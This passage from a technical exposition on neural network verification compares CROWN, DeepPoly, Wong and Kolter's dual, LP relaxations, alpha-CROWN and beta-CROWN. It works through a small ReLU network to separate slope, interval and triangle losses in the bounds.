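Lyu and colleagues still chose to give up self-consistency in their own method, which optimises the lines separately for different neurons. This can tighten each neuron's bounds, but Theorem 1 no longer guarantees that the pass finds the minimum of the one-line LP with its interval constraints.

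### What "equivalent" means

CROWN's backward pass, DeepPoly's back-substitution and Wong and Kolter's J give the same number when they use the same objective c, the same valid bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, and the same choice of lower slope α between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. This holds in exact arithmetic for a plain chain of layers with a box as the input set, provided that the upper line is the top edge of the triangle and every pass goes back to the input. The number is the value of a dual feasible solution of the fixed-bounds LP. If the chosen lines imply l and u, it is also the minimum of the one-line LP.

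Changing the slope rule while keeping l and u fixed gives a different feasible solution of the same dual. In the example, two such solutions have values −42 and −66. Both are lower bounds on the LP's minimum, and −42 is the tighter one.

Complete runs of Fast-Lin and CROWN usually differ in more than this, because each method also uses its slopes to compute l and u. Both methods compute the same l and u for the first hidden layer, so they bound the same LP for each neuron in the second. Their different slopes generally give different l and u for the second layer, so they bound different LPs from the third layer onwards.

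## A small network bounded by every method

The network in this section is small enough to check every bound by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, so the input box is centred at the origin and ε = 1. The first hidden layer has three neurons:

```
z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1      in [−3, 1]
z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1      in [−3, 1]
z₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 3      in [1, 5]
```

Their ReLU outputs are r₁, r₂ and r₃. First-layer intervals are always exact, so every method starts with the same l and u. The third neuron is always on, so r₃ = z₃. The other two are unstable and have the same triangle, whose top edge gives r ≤ (z + 3)/4. The parallel slope is therefore 1/4, and the adaptive slope is 0 because |l| = 3 exceeds u = 1.

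The last of the four bounds needs a second hidden layer with two neurons, p = max(0, w) and q = max(0, w + 2), where w = r₁ + r₂.

| | Quantity | Parallel slope | Adaptive slope | LP with the parallel method's intervals | Full LP | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lower bound on r₁ + r₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | lower bound on r₁ − r₃/4 | −1 | −1.25 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | upper bound on r₁ + r₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
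| D | lower bound on q − p | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |

A smaller number is better in row C, and a larger number is better in the other rows. The two LP columns can differ only in row D, because the other rows use only the first layer's intervals.

The parallel column applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1, and the adaptive column applies to CROWN and DeepPoly. With the parallel slope, the relaxation of r₁ is a parallelogram with vertical sides and corners at (−3, −0.75), (−3, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0.25). *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes Wong and Kolter's relaxation as a parallelogram of this kind and identifies it with DeepZ's zonotope, provided that DeepZ keeps all the earlier variables as dimensions.

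### Row A: one number derived three ways

Both coefficients in r₁ + r₂ are positive, so a lower bound uses only the lower lines. The table below shows the derivation for any slope α between 0 and 1. DeepPoly uses only 0 or 1, but Singh and colleagues prove that its substitution is sound for every α in between.

| Position | CROWN | DeepPoly's substitution | Wong and Kolter's dual |
|---|---|---|---|
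| ReLU outputs | h = (1, 1) | r₁ + r₂ | ν̂ = (−1, −1) |
| ReLU inputs | g = (α, α), constant 0 | αz₁ + αz₂ | ν = (−α, −α) |
| network inputs | g₀ = (2α, 0), constant −2α | 2αx₁ − 2α | ν̂₀ = (−2α, 0), bias term −2α |
| worst input | −2α − 2α = −4α | x₁ = −1 gives −4α | J = −2α − 0 − 2α + 0 = −4α |

The four terms of J are the bias term, the value at the centre, the perturbation term and the relaxation term. The last is zero because neither ν is positive. For each of the two neurons, the multipliers are

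```
μ = 1 − α   on r ≥ 0          τ = α   on r ≥ z          λ = 0   on the top edge
```

They satisfy both dual equations: (u − l)λ − μ − τ = −1 = ν̂, and uλ − τ = −α = ν.

Setting α = 1/4 gives a lower bound of −1, and setting α = 0 gives 0. With α = 0, the bound uses only r₁ ≥ 0 and r₂ ≥ 0, and their sum bounds the objective r₁ + r₂ below by 0. No method can improve on 0, because the network outputs 0 at x = (−1, 0).

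The same input shows why the parallel slope loses 1. Both pre-activations are −2 there and both outputs are 0, so each constraint r ≥ z has a slack of 2. Each of the two constraints has a weight of 1/4, so the total loss is 2 × 1/4 × 2 = 1.

The adaptive slope gives the tighter bound here only because of the biases. If both are changed from −1 to 0.1, z₁ and z₂ range over [−1.9, 2.1]. For the same objective, the adaptive rule then sets α = 1, and its bound drops to −1.8, the minimum of 2x₁ + 0.2. The parallel slope becomes 2.1/4 = 0.525 and gives the tighter bound, 0.525 × (−1.8) = −0.945. The true minimum and the LP's minimum are still 0.

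The adaptive bound is 0 while the biases are negative and jumps to about −2 as soon as they are positive, whereas the parallel bound stays near −1. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) plots such a jump for a single neuron, max(0, x + b) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. As b rises past 0, DeepPoly's lower bound falls from 1 to almost 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. The paper studies these jumps because they make DeepPoly's bound hard to use in gradient-based training.

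### Row B: the parallel slope wins

Since z₃ = z₁ + 4, the objective in row B depends on only one pre-activation:

```
r₁ − r₃/4  =  r₁ − z₁/4 − 1
```

Replacing r₁ with its lower line αz₁ leaves (α − 1/4)z₁ − 1, to be minimised over z₁ between −3 and 1.

| Lower slope | What remains | Worst z₁ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adaptive) | −z₁/4 − 1 | 1 | −1.25 |
| 1/4 (parallel) | −1 | any | −1 |
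| 1 | 3z₁/4 − 1 | −3 | −3.25 |

At the parallel slope, α = 1/4, z₁ cancels and the bound is exactly −1. The network reaches −1 wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1, which is where z₁ = 0, the kink of the ReLU. At the kink, an optimal dual solution can split its weight between r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, and here it has to. The bound is α − 1.25 for α below 1/4 and −3α − 0.25 for α above 1/4, so no other slope reaches −1. A rule that chooses only between slopes 0 and 1 therefore cannot find the LP's minimum here.

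The adaptive bound of −1.25 is attained at the input x = (1, 1). There z₁ = 1, but the lower line of slope 0 allows r₁ = 0. The triangle excludes this value because it also requires r₁ ≥ z₁, a constraint that the adaptive rule dropped.

The parallel slope works well here because it equals the weight 1/4 in the objective. If we replace that weight with k, where 0 < k < 1, the objective becomes r₁ − kz₁ − 4k and the best slope is k. For k = 1/2, the LP and the network both have a minimum of −2, while the parallel slope gives −2.25 and the adaptive slope gives −2.5. As in the earlier comparison of a and a − z, the best slope changes with the objective even though l and u stay the same.

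Rows A and B show that neither slope rule dominates the other, even on one network with identical intervals. This is common among relaxations. Balauca and colleagues compare four and find only one pair in which one method is always at least as tight as the other. They rank the rest by how many inputs each certifies in experiments.

### Row C: the triangles are the limit

An upper bound on r₁ + r₂ uses only the top edges, so the lower slope plays no part:

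```
r₁ + r₂  ≤  (z₁ + 3)/4 + (z₂ + 3)/4  =  x₁/2 + 1  ≤  1.5
```

A solver cannot improve on this bound, because the triangle LP has a feasible point with value 1.5. At x = (1, 0) both pre-activations are 0, and each triangle allows an output of up to 3/4. The network's actual output there is 0. Its largest output in the box is 1, at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), where one neuron is on and the other is off.

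The triangles treat the two neurons separately, but both depend on the same inputs. Their sum z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 2 is never positive, so the two neurons cannot both be on with positive outputs. A constraint on the pair can express this:

```
sum of the two top edges      r₁ + r₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/4 + 1.5
constraint on the pair        r₁ + r₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/4 + 1
```

The right side of the second line equals (x₁ + 1)/2. At the four corners of the input box, r₁ + r₂ equals this expression, since both are 1 when x₁ = 1 and 0 when x₁ = −1. Because r₁ + r₂ is convex in the inputs and (x₁ + 1)/2 is linear, the second line holds throughout the box. Adding this inequality to the LP lowers the upper bound to 1.

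*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method that relaxes several ReLUs jointly. Its example uses nearly the same pair of neurons, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ without the −1. The goal is to prove that the first ReLU output plus twice the second is at most 4. DeepPoly and the triangle LP both give an upper bound of 5. The joint relaxation of the two neurons adds one inequality of the kind above, which lowers the bound to the exact value, 4.

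They also measured the volume of the box that encloses all possible outputs of a larger network, a nine-layer MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer. The volume was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ when each neuron was relaxed separately with a triangle and 5.1 × 10⁷ when neurons were relaxed in pairs. On average, this narrows the range of each of the ten outputs by a factor of about five.

An even smaller network has the same problem. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) considers max(0, x) − max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1, with a separate neuron for each term. The function is always 0. The triangle LP can put one neuron on the upper edge of its triangle and the other on the lower boundary, so at x = 0 it allows any value from −1/2 to 1/2. A joint relaxation of the two neurons gives exactly 0. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*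 (2026) infers eight joint bounds for an example with five ReLUs and the same input box as the network in this section.

### Row D: a propagated bound beats an LP

In row D, w is the sum of two ReLU outputs, so it is never negative. Both second-layer neurons are therefore on, and q − p = (w + 2) − w = 2 for every input. Whether a method can prove this depends on the interval it computes for w.

With parallel slopes, rows A and C give w the interval [−1, 1.5]. The input of q then lies in [1, 3.5], so q is always on, but p is unstable. The top edge of its triangle has slope 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and the backward pass runs as follows:

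```
q − p  =  w + 2 − p
       ≥  w + 2 − 0.6(w + 1)  =  0.4w + 1.4          (top edge for p)
       ≥  0.4(z₁ + z₂)/4 + 1.4  =  0.2x₁ + 1.2       (parallel lower lines for r₁ and r₂)
       ≥  1
```

We now keep the intervals and solve the final LP exactly. The first-layer triangles include r₁ ≥ 0 and r₂ ≥ 0, so w ≥ 0 in this LP. The expression 0.4w + 1.4 is then at least 1.4, and the LP reaches this value at w = 0, p = 0.6 and q = 2. The true value of p at w = 0 is 0, but the LP allows p = 0.6 because p's triangle was built from the interval [−1, 1.5] for w.

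With adaptive slopes, the interval for w is [0, 1.5]. CROWN and DeepPoly both treat a neuron with l = 0 as always on, so p = w. The coefficients of w in q − p then cancel before the pass reaches the first layer, and the bound is 2. The full LP also gives l = 0 for w and a bound of 2.

Two separate losses make up the gap between 1 and 2 in the parallel column:

| Interval for w | Slopes for r₁ and r₂ in the final pass | Bound on q − p |
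|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1.5] | 1/4 | 1 |
| [−1, 1.5] | 0 | 1.4 |
| [0, 1.5] | any | 2 |

Better slopes in the final pass recover 0.4, the most an exact solver can recover with these intervals. The other 0.6 is the height of p's triangle at w = 0, and only a better interval can remove it. The better interval is also enough by itself, because the slopes don't matter once w has cancelled.

The result does not depend on l being exactly 0. If rounding made l equal to −δ for some tiny δ, p would be unstable, but its triangle would be less than δ high at w = 0. The adaptive bound would still be within about δ of 2.

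Interval arithmetic supplies the interval that the solver lacked. It gives r₁ and r₂ the range [0, 1] and w the range [0, 2], which is enough to show that p is always on. CROWN-IBP uses these intervals, so it would also prove the exact bound of 2, a tighter bound than an LP solver gets from the parallel method's intervals. Keeping the larger of the two lower bounds on w would have given the LP the missing information with almost no extra computation.

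*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that LP-based verifiers typically take their intervals from a faster method such as Wong and Kolter's. The paper points out that bound propagation can outperform such a verifier because it can improve the intervals as well as the final bound, whereas the LP works with fixed triangles. Of the algorithms that Salman and colleagues tested, LP-GREEDY (Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1) would give 1 on this network, LP-LAST 1.4, and LP-ALL, the full LP, 2.

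The survey *SoK*, citing Salman and colleagues, states that methods based on linear bounds cannot be tighter than those based on linear programming. This holds for the full LP, and for any LP whose intervals are at least as tight as those of the method it is compared with. In row D, CROWN's bound of 2 is tighter than the LP's 1.4 because the LP used a looser interval for w. The two methods were therefore bounding different linear programs.

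## Optimising the slopes up to the LP optimum

CROWN and related methods fix each lower slope by a rule, so their bounds usually fall short of the linear program's minimum. We can instead search for the slopes that give the highest bound on a particular objective. Weak duality guarantees a valid bound whenever the search stops. The highest bound the search can reach depends on strong duality and on whether l and u are implied bounds.

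### When the best multipliers reach the minimum

When the input set is a box, the best multipliers always reach the minimum of the fixed-bounds LP. For other input sets, the usual guarantee is Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point that satisfies every nonlinear inequality strictly but allows equality in the linear ones.

ReLU triangles over a Euclidean ball pass this test, because the centre x₀ lies strictly inside the ball and the values it produces in the network satisfy all the linear constraints. The condition can fail when the activation function is curved, or when a search adds constraints that exclude x₀. Salman and colleagues give an example of the second case, in which an input x between −1 and 1 passes through a ReLU with output a. The next layer computes a − 1, and a search has restricted that value to [0, 1]. The only feasible point is then x = 1, a = 1, which is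 a corner of the triangle and so does not satisfy all of the triangle's inequalities strictly.

Their Theorem 4.1 guarantees strong duality without Slater's condition if the functions that bound each activation have finite slopes on [l, u]. The proof considers small violations of every constraint and tracks how the error propagates through the layers. If the minimum falls at most in proportion to the violation, a separating hyperplane gives finite multipliers at which the dual value equals that minimum.

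The published proof of that estimate has a gap because it uses the distance to a layer's set of possible values before the set is restricted to the interval [l, u]. The conclusion still holds for a box but fails for a disc. Let x lie in the unit disc, require x₁ − 1 ≥ 0, and minimise x₂. Only the point (1, 0) is feasible, so the minimum is 0. Relaxing the requirement to x₁ − 1 ≥ −δ lowers the minimum to about −√(2δ) for small δ, and no constant multiple of δ bounds that drop. With a multiplier β on the original requirement, the dual value is β − √(1 + β²), which approaches 0 as β grows but never reaches it. The theorem's equality therefore still holds as a limit, which is enough for verification because some finite multiplier certifies any positive minimum.

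### The best slopes solve the fixed-bounds LP

Wong and Kolter's recursion covers only dual solutions without surplus, in which no neuron has weight on both the top edge and a lower side of its triangle. Strong duality guarantees that some dual solution attains the LP's minimum, but not that one without surplus does. We can prove that one without surplus does when the input set is a box and l and u are implied bounds.

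Start from any optimal multipliers and look at the last hidden layer. Suppose a neuron there has a surplus, so that we can remove an amount t from the weight on a lower side and t/(u − l) from the weight on the top edge. The removed parts add up to a constraint on z alone:

```
from a ≥ 0 and the top edge:     tu/(u − l) · (z − l)  ≥ 0
from a ≥ z and the top edge:    −tl/(u − l) · (u − z)  ≥ 0
```

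Since l and u are implied bounds, the constraints on earlier layers imply z ≥ l and z ≤ u. By linear programming duality, some nonnegative combination of those constraints proves each inequality. We can therefore move the surplus to the earlier layers without lowering the dual value.

This may create new surpluses there, so we repeat the step layer by layer towards the input. In the first layer, the box itself implies the bounds and the process ends. No surplus remains, and α = τ/(μ + τ) gives the slope at every neuron with weight on its lower sides. J at these slopes is at least the LP's minimum, and weak duality says it is at most that. Hence

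```
maximum of J over all α in [0, 1]  =  minimum of the fixed-bounds LP
```

Xu and colleagues derive this equality from the dual interpretation of α and rely on it. The equality holds for one objective at a time. In the small network of the previous section, the best slope for r₁ is 0 when the objective is r₁ + r₂ and 1/4 when it is r₁ − r₃/4. A classifier with nine rival classes therefore needs nine sets of slopes, and each hidden neuron needs one set for l and another for u.

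The equality can fail if the bounds are not implied. For example, the sum w = r₁ + r₂ from the same network has true range [0, 1], but the triangles allow values up to 1.5. Suppose a new neuron computes p = max(0, w − 0.5), and an exact solver has supplied the range [−0.5, 0.5] for its input w − 0.5. The fixed-bounds LP then gives p ≤ 0.5. A backward pass combines the top edge, p ≤ w/2, with w ≤ 1.5 and gets only p ≤ 0.75. It uses no lower line anywhere, so changing α cannot help. Adding twice the top edge to the constraint p ≥ w − 0.5 would give p ≤ 0.5, but that combination has a surplus.

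### Climbing towards the best slopes

The gradient of the bound has a simple form. Consider an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient h, and run the forward pass along the lines that the backward pass used, starting from the worst input. If the neuron's pre-activation on that run is z̃, then, except at kinks,

```
rate of change of the bound with α  =  h · z̃
```

The slope should increase if z̃ is positive and decrease if z̃ is negative. Its optimal value can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only at a kink or where z̃ is 0. If h is negative, the bound uses the neuron's upper line, so a small change in α has no effect.

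Each step of projected gradient ascent adds to every α a multiple of its gradient component, then moves any α outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint. Standard software computes the gradient by automatically differentiating the backward pass, so a step takes about as much work as a few passes.

For r₁ − r₃/4, the adaptive slope is α = 0, which gives a bound of −1.25. There z̃ = 1, so the bound rises with α until it reaches the LP's minimum of −1 at α = 1/4. Past this point z̃ = −3, so the bound falls. With a constant step of 0.1, α moves through 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then returns to 0, and the best bound is −1.05. Every bound is valid, so a program can keep the best one, but it has to shrink the steps to get closer to −1.

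Lyu and colleagues introduced such a search in 2019 under the name FROWN, short for *Fastened CROWN*. It chooses the lines separately for each neuron it bounds, varying only the lower slope for ReLUs and moving the point where a line touches the curve for curved activations. They compared it with a version of the full LP, which keeps both lower sides of the triangle and also solves for the hidden bounds. The table gives the average largest ε that each method certified on MNIST ReLU networks with box-shaped input sets. Both methods were timed on the same model of processor.

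| Network | CROWN | FROWN | LP | Time per image, FROWN | Time per image, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 11.9 s |
| 20 layers of 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
| 5 layers of 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| 7 layers of 100 | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | no result | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

FROWN obtained about two-thirds of the LP's improvement over CROWN on the first network and about nine-tenths on the next two. Its speed advantage over the LP grew with layer width. On networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Lyu and colleagues could not use the LP, and they sped up FROWN by optimising the lines for groups of neurons. For boxes, the gains on these networks were 1% to 9% with ReLU and 18% to 38% with sigmoid. In one test with a Euclidean ball, the certified radius fell by 0.6%, so this kind of search does not always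 improve on its starting rule in practice.

Curved activations gave a different ranking. On a 12-layer sigmoid network that diagnoses faults in electric motors, CROWN certified 0.078, the LP 0.108 and FROWN 0.151. Two lines fully describe the lower side of a ReLU's triangle, and every lower line with slope α is a mixture of them. A sigmoid has infinitely many tangents, but the LP used at most three lines on each side, so FROWN could choose lines missing from the LP.

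Xu and colleagues moved the search over slopes to graphics processors and used it to replace the LP solver inside branch and bound, the procedure that splits a problem into pieces until it can settle each one. The method is now called alpha-CROWN. Their formula for the lower bound has a minimum over α where there should be a maximum; read literally, it would select the worst slopes. They report that their verifier was about 30 times as fast as a basic LP-based search and up to 3 times as fast as the best recent complete verifiers. These figures are for the whole branch-and-bound search, so they reflect both bounds that are faster to compute and the processing of many pieces in parallel.

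### Slopes multiply across layers

J is not concave in the slopes because slopes from different layers multiply together. Lyu and colleagues prove that optimising the slopes is generally a non-convex problem for networks with more than two layers.

This can trap the search. Add a neuron to the small network with input v = r₁ − r₃/4 + 1.1 and output max(0, v), and minimise that output. With the adaptive slope in the first layer, v has the bounds [−0.15, 0.85], so the new neuron is unstable. Let α₁ be the slope for r₁ and α₂ the slope for the new neuron. For α₁ up to 1/4, the bound is

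```
J  =  α₂ · (α₁ − 0.15)
```

At α₁ = α₂ = 0, the bound J is 0. Raising α₁ alone doesn't change it, while raising α₂ alone, or both slightly, makes it negative. This point is therefore a local maximum, but J reaches the LP's minimum of 0.1 at α₁ = 1/4 and α₂ = 1.

The adaptive rule happens to start the search elsewhere, at α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, where J is −0.15. One gradient step of size 1/4 from there raises the bound to about 0.096. A gradient search may therefore fail to reach the best J, which equals the LP's minimum, and the bound can stop improving before it gets there.

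### Concave duals with the same optimum

Dvijotham and colleagues avoid the products by treating ν and ν̂ as separate variables. They take the dual of the original verification problem, which uses the exact equation a = max(0, z) instead of the triangle. When l and u bound each variable, minimising the Lagrangian splits into trivial single-variable problems. The dual value is a minimum of linear functions of the multipliers, so it is concave and every local maximum is global.

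De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, need only one variable per neuron. They give each hidden pre-activation two copies. One copy belongs to the linear layer that produces it, and the other to the ReLU that uses it. The multiplier on the requirement that the copies agree is ν. The dual value is then

```
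q(ν) = − Σ νᵢ·bᵢ − ν̂₀·x₀ − ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ + Σ m
          (i = 1, …, k)             (hidden neurons)

with νₖ = −c,   ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ νᵢ₊₁,   and for each hidden neuron
      m = min( 0,  lν,  u(ν − ν̂) )                  if l < 0 < u
      m = the minimum of (ν − ν̂)z over [l, u]       if l ≥ 0
      m = the minimum of νz over [l, u]             if u ≤ 0
```

Here ν̂ is a linear function of ν, so q is concave. A gradient step changes each ν in proportion to the difference between the two copies.

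De Palma and colleagues prove that, for the same ν, q is at least as high as the value of Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, whatever ν̂ the latter uses. The two values are equal if ν̂ = Wᵀν at every layer. Both duals have the same optimum, but De Palma and colleagues found that theirs gave tighter bounds in the same computing time.

A propagated bound supplies a starting point of equal value for both duals. Take the ν's from any backward pass and compare q with J term by term:

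- At an unstable neuron with ν̂ > 0, the pass sets ν = uν̂/(u − l). Then lν and u(ν − ν̂) both equal ulν̂/(u − l), which is negative, so m = l[ν]+, the neuron's term in J.
- At an unstable neuron with ν̂ ≤ 0, the pass sets ν = αν̂. Neither lν nor u(ν − ν̂) is negative, so m = 0, as in J.
- At a stable neuron, ν is ν̂ or 0, which makes the linear function in m zero.

So q(ν) = J. In a backward pass ν̂ = Wᵀν at every layer, so Dvijotham and colleagues' dual also equals J. The optimisation can start from a CROWN bound, found in one pass, and improve on it.

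Ascent on the concave dual can also leave the point where the search over slopes got stuck. Every ν in the hidden layers is zero there, and setting ν to −t for the new neuron, −t/4 for r₁ and t/4 for r₃ raises q to 0.1t for any t up to 1. The search over slopes could not make this move. At α₂ = 0 the coefficient that reaches r₁ is zero, so changing α₁ alone has no effect, and a small change in α₂ makes that coefficient nonzero but applies the existing, poor value of α₁ to it.

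Both concave duals can also use bounds that are not implied. In the earlier example with p, setting ν = 0 and ν̂ = 1 for the new neuron gives m = min(0, 0, −0.5) = −0.5, which proves p ≤ 0.5. In effect, a ν that differs from its backward-pass value puts weight on an interval constraint.

| Variables in the search | Number | Shape of the problem | Can use bounds that are not implied |
|---|---|---|---|
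| slopes α | one per unstable neuron, between 0 and 1 | not concave | no |
| ν and ν̂ (Dvijotham and colleagues) | two per neuron, unrestricted | concave | yes |
| ν (De Palma and colleagues) | one per neuron, unrestricted | concave | yes |

### Starting from the exact ReLU does not help

Dvijotham and colleagues derive their dual without introducing the triangle, but for ReLUs its optimum equals that of Ehlers's triangle LP, so it cannot give a tighter bound. Salman and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 extends this result to other activations, including sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over non-overlapping windows.

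Once the multipliers have moved the equations into the objective, the Lagrangian contains a linear function of z and a for each neuron. For a ReLU, this function attains its minimum over the triangle at one of the corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which all lie on the ReLU's graph. Minimising over the graph therefore gives the same value as minimising over the triangle. For general activations, the same holds for the graph and its convex hull, provided that no two outputs of the layer share an input.

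In the network, r₁ + r₂ never exceeds 1, but the triangle LP and the dual of the exact problem both give a best upper bound of 1.5. The difference is a duality gap. To close it, a method must either add information that connects the neurons or split the problem.

### What a split adds

Branch and bound often splits a problem in two by fixing the sign of one unstable neuron's input z. The ReLU is on in the subproblem with z ≥ 0 and off in the one with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so a backward pass no longer needs a triangle relaxation for it. But the pass also has to use the new inequality on z, which the earlier layers' constraints do not imply.

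The Lagrangian accommodates it with one multiplier, β ≥ 0. For a neuron fixed on, we add −βz, which is at most 0 in that piece. For one fixed off, we add βz. Setting the coefficient of z to zero gives

```
fixed on:     ν − ν̂ − β = 0,   so   ν = ν̂ + β
fixed off:    ν + β = 0,        so   ν = −β
```

*Beta-CROWN* uses these modified steps. The inequality has no constant term, so the formula for J stays the same, and β affects the bound through the ν that the neuron passes down. In CROWN's notation, a neuron fixed on passes down h − β and one fixed off passes down β. A gradient search can optimise β along with the slopes, resetting it to 0 if it becomes negative.

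The earlier proof also works for the LP with splits. An optimal dual solution exists if the piece contains a feasible point, and we can again move any surplus towards the input without changing the multipliers on the splits. For a box-shaped input set, the best J over α and β therefore equals the minimum of the fixed-bounds LP with the split constraints, provided that the l and u of each remaining unstable neuron follow from the constraints on earlier layers and from splits in the same or earlier layers.

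In the small network, one split is enough to find the true maximum of r₁ + r₂. If the first neuron is off, then r₁ = 0 and r₂ is at most 1. If it is on, then r₁ = z₁, but with the old interval [−3, 1] for z₂ the upper bound on the sum is still 1.5, even from an LP that includes z₁ ≥ 0. The split has to improve the interval first:

```
z₂  ≤  z₂ + βz₁  =  (1 + β)x₁ + (β − 1)x₂ − 1 − β  ≤  |β − 1|
```

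Without the multiplier, the bound is 1. With β = 1 it is 0, so the second neuron is always off and the sum is at most z₁, which never exceeds 1. Both pieces now have the exact bound. According to the abstract of *Beta-CROWN*, the method generally beats typical LP verifiers with split constraints when it also optimises the bounds of intermediate layers, and it would do so on this piece.

Splits can also contradict each other, which leaves a piece that contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues pointed out that a backward pass which ignores the split constraints cannot detect this, so a search that relies on one may keep an empty piece for ever and is not complete. They called an LP solver when they needed to check whether a piece was empty. The β multipliers can also detect an empty piece. If the first two biases in the small network were −1.1, then z₁ + z₂ would be at most −0.2, and the two neurons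 could not both be on. In the piece that requires both to be on, giving each split the multiplier β adds at least 0.2β to the lower bound on any objective. The bound rises without limit as β grows, and the search can discard the piece once the bound is positive.

*Beta-CROWN* reports complete verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than LP-based branch and bound. A tool built on it, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the 2021 competition for neural network verifiers.

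### Constraints on several neurons

Cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies, enter the pass in the same way. The pair constraint for the small network was r₁ + r₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/4 + 1. To bound r₁ + r₂ from above, we minimise −(r₁ + r₂) and add the constraint with a multiplier γ ≥ 0:

```
−(r₁ + r₂)  ≥  −(r₁ + r₂) + γ( r₁ + r₂ − (z₁ + z₂)/4 − 1 )
```

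The coefficient of each ReLU output changes from −1 to γ − 1. The pass replaces the outputs with their lines as usual, then adds −γ/4 to the coefficient of each input and −γ to the constant. For γ between 0 and 1, the resulting upper bound on r₁ + r₂ is 1.5 − γ/2, so γ = 1 gives the exact value of 1 without a split.

GCP-CROWN (2022) generalises bound propagation to arbitrary cutting planes in this way. Multi-neuron methods, such as the partial relaxation published in 2026, also supply inequalities. Each new inequality adds one variable to the dual and can raise the LP's minimum but never lower it. Any nonnegative multipliers still give a valid bound, so a method can add many constraints and optimise their multipliers only roughly. It is harder to find inequalities that are both valid and useful.

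### Can alpha-CROWN be tighter than an LP?

Xu and colleagues claim that optimised bounds can outperform LP verifiers. This is possible because alpha-CROWN can keep improving the hidden bounds while it optimises the final one, so the two methods bound different programs. Weak duality still holds, since for fixed l and u no choice of slopes gives a lower bound above the LP optimum.

The objective q − p from the small network shows how. The parallel slope gives the interval [−1, 1.5] for w = r₁ + r₂, and the LP built on it has a minimum of 1.4. Now let the slope α vary in the pass that computes the lower bound on w. That bound is −4α, and if the final pass uses its best slopes, the final bound is

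```
2 − 6α/(1.5 + 4α)
```

The bound is 1.4 at α = 1/4 and rises as α falls, reaching the true minimum of 2 at α = 0. Gradient ascent can find this improvement because it also differentiates the final bound through l. The LP solver could not, because l was a constant in its program.

The full LP also gives 2, and alpha-CROWN can never exceed the full LP's bound. The proof uses the fact that the triangle for a smaller interval lies inside the triangle for a larger one. Suppose [l′, u′] lies inside [l, u]. The smaller triangle has corners (l′, 0), (0, 0) and (u′, u′), which all lie on the lower sides of the larger triangle, so the larger triangle contains the smaller one. If the smaller interval makes the neuron stable, the triangle shrinks to a piece of the ReLU's graph, which the larger triangle also contains. Tightening any interval therefore cannot add points to the relaxed set, so the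 LP's minimum cannot fall.

We can now compare the two methods layer by layer. In layer 1, their intervals are equal. Suppose that in all layers before layer i, each interval from the full LP lies inside the corresponding one from alpha-CROWN. For a neuron in layer i,

```
alpha-CROWN's l  ≤  minimum of the LP with alpha-CROWN's intervals
                 ≤  minimum of the LP with the full LP's intervals  =  the full LP's l
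```

The first step follows from weak duality and the second from nesting. The same argument applies to u and, at the end, to the objective c·zₖ. Intersecting alpha-CROWN's intervals with those from interval arithmetic does not change the conclusion, because the triangle LP also implies the interval-arithmetic bounds.

In principle, optimising the slopes can reach the LP optimum. If every hidden bound has its own slopes and the search finds the best ones each time, each l and u equals the optimum of its LP, and so does the final bound. This takes two searches per hidden neuron, just as the full LP takes two programs. Sharing slopes among neurons saves work but can lose tightness, since two neurons in the same layer may need different slopes for the same ReLU. De Palma and colleagues save more work inside branch and bound by computing the hidden bounds only once, before the first split. They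 found that examining more pieces in the same time helped more than tighter intervals.

Lyu and colleagues report one result in which FROWN appears to beat the LP optimum. On the MNIST network with five layers of 20 ReLUs, with a Euclidean ball as the input set, the average certified radius is 0.571 for FROWN and 0.559 for the LP. If both were optimised exactly on the same images, FROWN's average could not be larger. For other cases in which the LP did worse than expected, they suggest that the solver may not have converged or that the random choice of test images affected the averages. Either could also explain this result.

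The ceiling also depends on both methods having the same constraints. Alpha-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a full LP if it uses an exact solver's intervals, a split or a cutting plane that the LP lacks. Once the LP has the same information, its bound is again at least as tight.

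## How far the bounds fall short in practice

A fast bound can fall short of the true minimum p* because the final pass uses poor slopes, because the intervals [l, u] are too wide, or because the triangles contain points that no network produces. Two linear programs separate these effects. Let J be the fast bound, F the minimum of the fixed-bounds LP with the same l and u, and P the minimum of the full LP. Then

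```
p* − J   =   (F − J)    +    (P − F)     +    (p* − P)
            slope loss    interval loss     triangle loss
```

None of the three losses is negative if l and u come from backward passes or interval arithmetic. In the small network, the parallel method's bound on q − p had a slope loss of 0.4 and an interval loss of 0.6. The upper bound on r₁ + r₂ had only a triangle loss, of 0.5.

Poor slopes in the passes that bound the hidden neurons count as interval loss, because they affect the final bound only through l and u. The full LP's intervals are also usually wider than the exact ones, and the looseness this causes counts as triangle loss.

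### How errors grow with depth

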